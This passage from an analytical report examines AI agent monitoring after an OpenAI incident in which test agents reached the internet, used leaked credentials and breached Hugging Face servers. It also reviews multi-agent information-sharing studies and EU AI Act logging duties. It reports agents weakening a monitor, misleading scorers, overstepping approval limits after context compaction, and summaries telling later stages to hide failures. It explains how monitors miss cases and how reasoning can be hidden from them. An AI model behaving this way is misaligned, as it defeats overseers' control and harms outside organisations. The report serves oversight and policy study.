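| | False alarm rate of 0.1% | False alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
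| Total alerts | About 10,090 | About 1,090 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Staff time at ten minutes per alert | About 1,680 hours | About 180 hours |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 10 or 11 | Just over one |

At the higher rate, reviewers would go through about 112 alerts for each real problem. The company could afford ten reviewers, but they would probably develop alert fatigue. At the lower rate, there would be about 12 alerts for each real problem, and one person could almost handle the job.

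Ten minutes per alert may be too little, because Wijk and colleagues needed a lot of surrounding text to make sense of a short passage. If each alert took an hour, even the lower rate would require about 1,090 hours a month, the work of nearly seven reviewers.

OpenAI's March figures look better than those in either column. With 20 million runs in five months, its monitor would have produced about 200 moderate alerts a month, or 33 hours of work at ten minutes each. Even if all of these alerts had been false, they would have affected only about 0.005 percent of runs.

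But a monitor can achieve a low false alarm rate by flagging only blatant cases. OpenAI may have kept the number of alerts manageable partly by missing subtler problems, and its figures don't rule this out. To judge this, outsiders would need to know the share of problems the monitor catches in a set of runs with known problems, as well as its false alarm rate.

A much larger share of a monitor's alerts is real when problems are common. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July, and roughly 1,200 of them used the second message board. If there were 30,000 agents, the example monitor with the 0.1 percent false alarm rate would have flagged about 1,080 of the 1,200 and only about 29 other agents. Harmless behavior in a hacking test looks suspicious, so a more realistic false alarm rate might be 10 percent. Even then, more than a quarter of the alerts would have been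 real.

So a monitor would have been easier to use on the July evaluations than on the coding agents, where OpenAI did run one. The company could not have known how many agents would misbehave in the evaluations. It had an obvious reason to expect trouble, though, because it was testing how well its models could hack with the usual safeguards off.

### The rules after July

OpenAI's new rules cover much more than coding. They require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for its results. For the newer Astra models, the rules require monitoring for all tool use. The technical report calls coverage of every workload with tools a "goal", so part of this was still a plan in August.

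OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

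The pause rule may be the most important change, because it reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The people who want to continue must prove the alert is false. The on-call staff who let the run continue on June 27 could not have proved this, because the alert was accurate.

But the rule applies only to alerts ranked as severe. In March, OpenAI's top severity level was for behavior such as scheming. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on a test, so a monitor that ranked alerts by motive might have rated their behavior as only moderate.

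OpenAI's newer plan ranks behavior more by what an agent does. Violating a critical security boundary is enough to trigger a page. The plan's triggers for escalation include attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organization's security. Reviewers can often recognize these acts without deciding what the agent wanted or believed, which Anthropic's investigators got wrong at first.

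In the plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who can stop or restart a run, isolate a system, and notify outsiders. Clear authority to act would address a problem that better monitoring cannot fix. In August, however, OpenAI was still developing the triggers and had not yet specified which teams must take part.

OpenAI's timeline gives an idea of how much the time limits would help. On June 26, agents obtained administrator access to the software store at 20:15 UTC and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. If a monitor had flagged the access immediately, and sending the notice and assessing it had each taken the full half hour, the pause would have come at about 21:15. That would have been too late to prevent the accounts, but before 23:01, when agents brought in an add-on of the kind they later used to run their own commands. OpenAI did not shut the agents out of the store until July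 5, almost nine days later.

False alarms do more harm under these rules, because a mistaken page can stop a large experiment as well as waste ten minutes. In the example of 10 million runs, suppose one alert in a hundred is severe enough to page someone. The higher false alarm rate would mean about three pages a day, including nights and weekends, and the lower rate about one every three days. With three a day, managers would soon want to raise the threshold. Target's security team faced a similar choice when it turned off automatic deletion.

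The monitors also depend on agents still writing down what they are doing. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The model can learn to leave out the incriminating part and still misbehave. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought for this reason. OpenAI now plans to rely more on reward models, which score behavior during training, to discourage misconduct. This should not make the monitors less effective as long as the reward models do not score the chain of thought.

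Agents can also interfere with monitoring directly. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks.

### Would the current monitor have caught the break-in?

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Readers can check this against the dates in the report, though the result depends slightly on which event counts as the start of the breach. Agents first made a Hugging Face server disclose internal information at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and first ran a command of their own on one at 16:07 that day.

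| Event | Time in July (UTC) | Hours before first disclosure | Hours before first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 8th, 00:06 | 77 | 88 |
| First message on the second board | 8th, 16:01 | 61 | 72 |
| Agents run commands in an outside company's application | 9th, 08:30 | 44 | 56 |
| Agents upload files using another organization's leaked credentials | 9th, 18:59 | 34 | 45 |
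| An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials | 10th, 09:41 | 19 | 30 |

At least four serious events took place more than a day before the breach by either definition. The monitor only needed to detect that agents were using the internet without permission, or that they had broken into someone else's application, rather than predict an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's claim is somewhat modest, since a monitor that detected the first event would have paged staff more than three days before the breach. OpenAI has not disclosed which event its monitor would have flagged.

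The number of agents also supports the claim, because a monitor reading so many transcripts did not have to be very good to flag at least one. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 5 percent chance of recognizing the problem in each of 50 transcripts, and its mistakes were independent, it would have had a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one. The true chance was probably lower, because a monitor that misses the problem in one transcript may miss it in others for the same reason.

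The agents hid little from OpenAI's monitors. They tried to mislead the automatic scorer, for example by erasing or altering their outputs, but described these attempts openly in their chains of thought. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read.

The main reason for doubt is still that OpenAI tuned its monitors with hindsight. If it then tested a tuned monitor on the same incident, the result shows that the monitor can now recognize a repeat of July. It is poor evidence of how well the monitor OpenAI had in early July would have done, or how well the current one will do when agents try something new.

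OpenAI's preliminary experiments with the "auto-review" mode of its coding product may be more informative. In this mode, a second model checks actions that need extra permission before the agent carries them out. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested from the incident. OpenAI doesn't mention adjusting the reviewer with hindsight, so the result supports the view that an ordinary AI reader could have recognized the attack. But those runs were already known to be bad, and OpenAI has not published how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless ones.

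False alarms matter a lot here because the monitor would have been reading a hacking test. If it had paged the security team about hundreds of agents that were only doing the exercise, the team might have turned it off or stopped answering its pages before July 8. The claim that the monitor would have paged the team is therefore useful only if that page would have stood out from the false alarms.

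The responders would also have had to stop the run, which they had not done on June 27. If the pause rule had been in force, a page on July 8 could well have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI wrote that rule after the incident too. The claim is therefore more convincing for the whole new system, including the rule, than for the monitor OpenAI already had in July.

OpenAI could check this by running the monitor it had on July 7 over all the ExploitGym transcripts from the following week, including the harmless ones. It could then publish when the first severe alert would have appeared and how many false alerts would have come before it. It could also test the current monitor on incidents that nobody used to improve it, such as the AISI runs or the Mythos 5 run that Anthropic's monitor mostly missed.

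## Experiments with agents that each hold part of the facts

A monitor that reads every transcript can still miss a problem if each transcript contains only one piece of it. A company might leave it to the agents to put the pieces together, since they can exchange messages in seconds and don't work in rival departments. Researchers have tested how well agents do this, using a method that psychologists developed for people in the 1980s.

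### The hidden-profile test

In a hidden-profile test, each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favor a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the private facts.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and each rival had four good and four bad. When every student read all the points, 83 percent of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together the four students still had all eight good points, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A. The students knew that others might have information they lacked. In one version, support for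 A fell during the discussion, from 25 to 20 percent of students.

Probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 percent chance of coming up, while a private fact, known to only one of them, has a 30 percent chance. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), a later study of groups of three, found that decision quality depended only on how much private information the members discussed.

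In an invented example, a factory pump keeps overheating, and three agents must recommend which part to replace. All three know that the pump makes a grinding noise near its bearing and that a worn bearing caused the last two breakdowns. Each also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent's source | Private fact | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | The pump's valve came from batch 7 | Nothing |
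| Supplier notices | Batch 7 valves stick at high flow | Nothing, unless this pump has one |
| Sensor readings | The pump overheats only at high flow | Little, since a worn bearing might do the same |

Each agent alone would blame the bearing, but their private facts together point to the valve. If the agents compared only their conclusions, they would all agree and replace the wrong part. To identify the valve, one agent has to share a batch number that looks irrelevant, or another has to ask for it, and then someone has to combine all three facts.

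Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show mathematically why comparing conclusions can fail. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging their estimates. In a more complicated version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. A monitor that passes on only a suspicion score could lose information in the same way.

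Asking first can also save a lot of text. If one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one another agent needs, it must send all 64 bits. If the other agent asks, the question takes six bits and the answer one. Under a tight message limit, Chu and Shen's agents answered all 100 such cases correctly when they asked first, compared with 74 when they didn't. The advantage disappeared when the whole table could fit into one compact message.

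### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. The paper tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four agents. In one task, the agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to a city with well-supplied hotels. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

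After discussion, agents that each held part of the facts chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 percent when the facts were divided and 98 percent when they were complete. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent when they had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when they had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and just under a third for the agents. Three tasks are too few for a firm comparison, but the agents, like people, were clearly less accurate after discussion than when they had all the facts.

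The agents failed mainly at sharing their facts and asking each other for facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion raised accuracy only to 24.1 percent, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned.

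*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its agents stated their private facts in full only 1.7 percent of the time, though this count would miss reworded facts. A separate copy of the model chose correctly less often after reading the whole discussion (25.6 percent of cases) than with no notes at all (35.9 percent), presumably because the discussion mostly repeated the misleading shared facts.

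The model also gave more weight to a fact if its label listed several agents who had stated it. On one set of tasks where the model had all the facts, removing these labels raised its accuracy from 72.8 to 97.2 percent. The agents had not checked the facts independently, so more names on a label did not mean more evidence, as with some of the signatures on NASA's paperwork.

However, HiddenBench is a harsh test. Its instructions limit agents to one or two sentences per message and don't warn them that others may have different facts. When Li and colleagues added such a warning on the three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3 to 36.7 percent. They also kept only tasks in which an agent without the private facts would usually choose wrongly, and such misleading tasks are rare in everyday work.

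The weakness also seems fairly easy to reduce, and much faster to address than the way NASA's departments talked to one another. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80 percent. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used a controller program that can ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 43 to 100 percent, higher than the 95 percent it reached when given all the facts from the start.

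### Sharing without combining

Agents can also fail even when they share information readily. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an equal slice of the data for a computing problem, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. It tested three models on 30 tasks, with 2 to 100 agents. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9 percent of the time on average. Its success rate was 62 percent on the easiest group of tasks and 12 percent on the hardest.

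These agents exchanged many messages and often organized themselves sensibly. But in 37 percent of the runs that the researchers classified, agents submitted an answer too early. One did so after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 30 percent of the classified runs the agents could not agree, and in 29 percent they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

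*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. Across eight models, dividing the key facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in longer documents, as they would in most jobs.

One cause was that coordinating agents asked narrow questions. A coordinating agent that didn't know which facts a colleague had would ask about one point and get an answer on only that point, even if the colleague had several relevant facts. Linda Ham's inquiries before the Columbia accident had a similar gap.

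Telling every agent to contribute more can backfire. In one set of tax problems, some agents had long documents but none of the key facts. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages, success rose from 21 to 69 percent. Having every agent share everything worked on HiddenBench because each agent had only a few short facts.

| Study | Group | Correct with divided facts | Correct with complete facts | Main failure |
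|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus | Four students | 18% | 83% | Sharing |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly four agents, 15 models | 30% | 81% | Sharing and asking |
| Imel and colleagues | Three or four agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 90% | Sharing |
| Liu and colleagues | Two agents, GPT-OSS-120B, hardest tasks | 41% | 80% | Combining |

### Warnings lost in summaries

Companies often arrange agents in a hierarchy, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to sub-agents, reads their reports and reports to a person. Information can get lost on its way down or up the hierarchy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) found that the coordinator failed to pass on details its sub-agents needed in 29 of 292 software projects. In one, it left out the name of a data field, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that sub-agents searching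 for information did not always report failed searches to the coordinator, which then sent them back to the same obstacle. Telling them to report failures helped only a little.

A single agent also summarizes its own record during a long task, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The summaries kept about 81 percent of the instructions overall, but lost 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2 percent of feature requests. This happened even though the summarizing model had explicit instructions to keep such prohibitions. An agent can often work out a missing feature request from the code it has already written, but the code may contain no trace of a prohibition.

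In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87 percent of tests when the summary omitted those limits, and in none when it included them.

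Summaries can also remove doubts. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) passed notes marked as unverified through two small models, one that summarized them and another that compressed the result. The models often shortened a note to a bare statement that someone had authorized the request. AI monitors approved almost no risky requests when the mark was intact, but approved 57 to 81 percent after the notes had passed through both models. However, the mark also made the monitors reject many safe requests, and one monitor rejected all the safe requests.

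*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to NASA's layers of review, where the single page on the O-rings lost its warning about temperature. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full record. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

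The length limit caused only a small part of the loss, since 300 characters were enough to state all the rules of any game. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writers could also read the full record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little.

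NASA's reviews resembled this chain, because each level worked mainly from what the level below had prepared. Such a chain loses knowledge like the link between cold and O-ring damage, because no single flight could establish that link. Liu's result suggests that staff should have written the page for the top review from the flight records rather than from Marshall's 18-page briefing. A company that uses agents can do this more cheaply than NASA could, as long as it keeps the original transcripts.

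Some summaries also mislead because they contain instructions for the next stage of a run to hide failures or invent data. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures from training, where these made up 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's. This appears to be the behavior that OpenAI's partial monitor took six weeks to detect. If the rates were similar in those weeks, such summaries were probably too common for sampling alone to explain the delay.

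### Informed agents and uninformed people

Most of these experiments use short, artificial problems with one right answer, and many use models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models may share more. Liu tested a recent model, gpt-6.1-sol, and found that stronger models still lost knowledge in the chain, but only in harder games. There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that data on agent failures remains scarce and that companies have reputational reasons not to report them.

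The OpenAI incident is the strongest evidence that agents can pool knowledge well. The agents on the message board shared what they had without anyone telling them to cooperate. This was easier for them than for the agents in HiddenBench, which had no sign that anything was missing. An agent that can't find a database file knows exactly what to ask for and can leave the question on the board for later agents. Only a small minority of the agents in the test used the board, so their success doesn't show that agents usually share.

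But none of this pooling informed the people in charge at OpenAI. The experiments would not detect such a failure, because they measure whether the agents reach the right answer or keep to their instructions, not whether a responsible person learns anything. Park and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding only the team's final decision, and the coordinating agent learned to question every other agent. That training gave the agents a reason to inform one another but not a person.

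## The EU AI Act: a duty to keep logs and a weaker duty to read them

A law could give companies a reason to ensure that a person learns what their agents have recorded. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for recording, storing, monitoring and reporting. These rules cover high-risk AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act has no separate rules for agents, so these rules cover a company's agents only if they are used for a high-risk task.

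The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A bank that buys lending agents from a software company is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both.

### The duties and their dates

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
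| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
| 14 and 26 | Make human oversight possible, and assign people to it | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
| 26 | Monitor the system in operation | Deployer | Same dates |
| 72 | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance | Provider | Formally August 2, 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | Formally August 2, 2026 |

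Article 12, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, so lawmakers expected someone to use them. But the provider largely decides which events are relevant. The article lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as when each use began and ended, but not for lending systems. It also doesn't settle whether a provider must record an agent's chain of thought.

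The duty to store logs is the most definite. Article 19 requires providers to keep them for at least six months, and Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

The duties that come closest to requiring someone to read the logs are vaguer than the duty to keep them. Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice anomalies and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often point to an organization chart as proof of oversight. It would rather see a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening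 and an escalation route.

Article 72 comes closest to a duty to read logs. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data on how their systems perform. Where relevant, they must also analyze how a system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter for agents that pass work to one another. However, the provider writes the monitoring plan, and the article doesn't require anyone to read the actual logs.

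Most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028.

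The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the performance monitoring requirement lists both articles as applying to AI in certain regulated products since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates, and Article 111 exempts most systems that reach the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterward. So the two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

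That exemption could last for years, because it also applies to further copies of a system already on the market. A bank could buy lending software in 2029 and have none of these duties if the first copy went on sale in 2027 and the design had not changed. Replacing the AI model behind a fleet of agents might count as a significant change, but the amending regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't cover that case.

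### Four months in a bank's logs

Suppose a bank buys newly designed lending agents that are fully subject to the Act. From January 10, 2028, the agents cannot find some applicants' addresses in an updated property register. Each time, they log "address not found", raise the applicant's risk score and refuse the loan. The bank handles 30,000 applications a month, and about 600 are refused this way, nearly all from three neighborhoods. On May 10, an analyst looking into a complaint discovers the pattern.

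It is fairly clear who must store the entries. The bank must keep the logs it controls, along with the other records that financial law requires, and the software company must keep any it controls. All the entries still exist in May, though a company that had to meet only the six-month minimum could have started deleting them in July.

It is much less clear who should have noticed. If the software company's instructions told the bank to check its approval rate every month, the bank could have followed them without anyone opening the log. It would have seen a drop of at most two percentage points, which could have had many causes. The duty to monitor is even less direct for banks than for other deployers, because Article 26 treats banks as having met it if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules may be strict, but the AI Act itself doesn't require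 anyone at the bank to look at these entries. The software company had to analyze performance data, but might never have received the bank's logs.

All the reporting duties depend on what someone knows. If the bank has "reason to consider" that the agents may present a risk, for example to people's fundamental rights, it must suspend them and inform the software company and the authorities. It must also inform them immediately when it has "identified" a serious incident. Under Article 73, the software company must report to the authorities as soon as it has established a probable link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the bank "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious incidents that break the law across several EU countries or irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

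If the reporting period starts when the bank discovers the pattern, the software company has until May 25 to report. If the analyst had found the pattern on January 17, the deadline would have been February 1. A report filed by either deadline would be on time, but the bank would have wrongly refused about 140 people by the earlier discovery and about 2,400 by the later one.

A regulator might get around this by relying on the words "reason to consider". A bank with hundreds of identical log entries on its own servers arguably had reason to consider a risk, even if the entries were unread. It would be harder to argue that the bank had "identified" an incident or become "aware" of one.

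Article 73 also doesn't specify whose awareness counts within a company. If a clerk had noticed the pattern in March and told only her team leader, the 15 days might have started then, or only when someone with more responsibility recognized an incident. If the clerk's knowledge counts, the bank could cause a missed deadline without its managers learning there was one, whereas poor internal communication delays the deadline if only the managers' knowledge counts. The same question would arise for the message board that only some of OpenAI's staff knew about.

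Someone also has to see many log entries together to know there is anything to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes violations of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods, so the bank's pattern would probably qualify, but a single mistaken refusal would not. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for focusing on single agents and single failures when harm can also build up over many events.

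The AI Act might not have required a report if the same fault had only cost the bank money. In financial services, the Act requires additional reporting only for incidents involving fundamental rights, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Banks report major technical failures under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

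The log is better protected once someone has reported an incident. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the Commission's draft, changing log files may count as such an alteration.

### Invoice agents, test runs and AI laboratories

Many fleets of agents fall outside these rules. Checking invoices and writing ordinary software are not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't require the wholesaler to keep or read its agents' logs. Nor does it require AI companies to do so for most of the coding agents they use internally.

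The Act also leaves out most training and testing at AI laboratories, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July break-in therefore probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, relying on the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European AI Office. OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. They argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act. Their argument is plausible for this incident, but they accept that companies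 might not report one that involved only unreleased models.

They also point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits models badly. "Serious harm to property" seems to mean physical property, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission reads the definition as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in but did not report a May episode in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages.

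A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a model that misbehaves without causing concrete harm has no obvious deadline. This is a serious gap for a company trying to catch problems early, because such misbehavior can be a warning, as OpenAI's first message board was.

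The code also requires companies to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Companies must give the people who do them enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This addresses structural secrecy more directly than the high-risk rules do, because it concerns who can find out what. But a company could fill all four jobs and still have no one assigned to a particular set of transcripts, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's monitoring of its hacking tests.

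The Commission can also ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Such questions may prompt a company to search its old transcripts, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's accident, but only after the agents have acted.

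California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, goes further than the EU AI Act in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But LawAI, a legal research organization, observes that developers have to submit only the assessments they choose to carry out, so they can reveal less by investigating less. The law separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four categories apply only after severe harm. LawAI recommends covering a model's escape from its developer's controls even if no harm follows, and requiring developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures". The second proposal, which is meant to discourage willful blindness, would come close to a duty to look for incidents. California had not adopted it when LawAI made the recommendation.

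### Whether the law should require more reading

Requiring people to read every log would be extremely expensive. If reading one application's log took ten minutes, the bank in the example would need 5,000 hours a month, or about 31 full-time reviewers, to find 600 entries. AI readers would reduce the hours, as they did for METR and Redwood, but people would still have to check their findings.

Such a duty would also be intrusive. Loan files contain details of people's income, debts and family circumstances, and agents' transcripts can reveal how employees work. AI readers make the work cheaper, but it remains intrusive because somebody must still open the files they flag. More reading could also produce more reports than authorities can use. The Commission defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action.

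On the other hand, a duty only to store logs can leave a complete record that helps investigators but does not protect people from harm in the meantime. In the bank's case, the log would let the analyst identify every wrongly refused applicant in May, so the bank could reconsider their applications, but some of them might already have lost a home they were trying to buy.

Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a problem can discourage it from reading its logs, because a search may reveal something it must report and so start the deadline. The Act's monitoring and oversight duties should limit this incentive, since an authority could penalize a bank for neglecting them. But the authority would probably learn of the neglect only after something had gone wrong.

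A duty to have a working method of detection seems better than either extreme. A monthly count of error messages by neighborhood would have shown the problem in the first month, without anyone at the bank reading 30,000 files. It would have taken minutes and exposed nobody's finances. The weakness is that someone must choose what to count, and a bank that had never thought about property registers might have counted refusals by age and income instead. Regulators could partly test for this by planting a few known faults in a copy of the system and timing how long the bank takes to find them.
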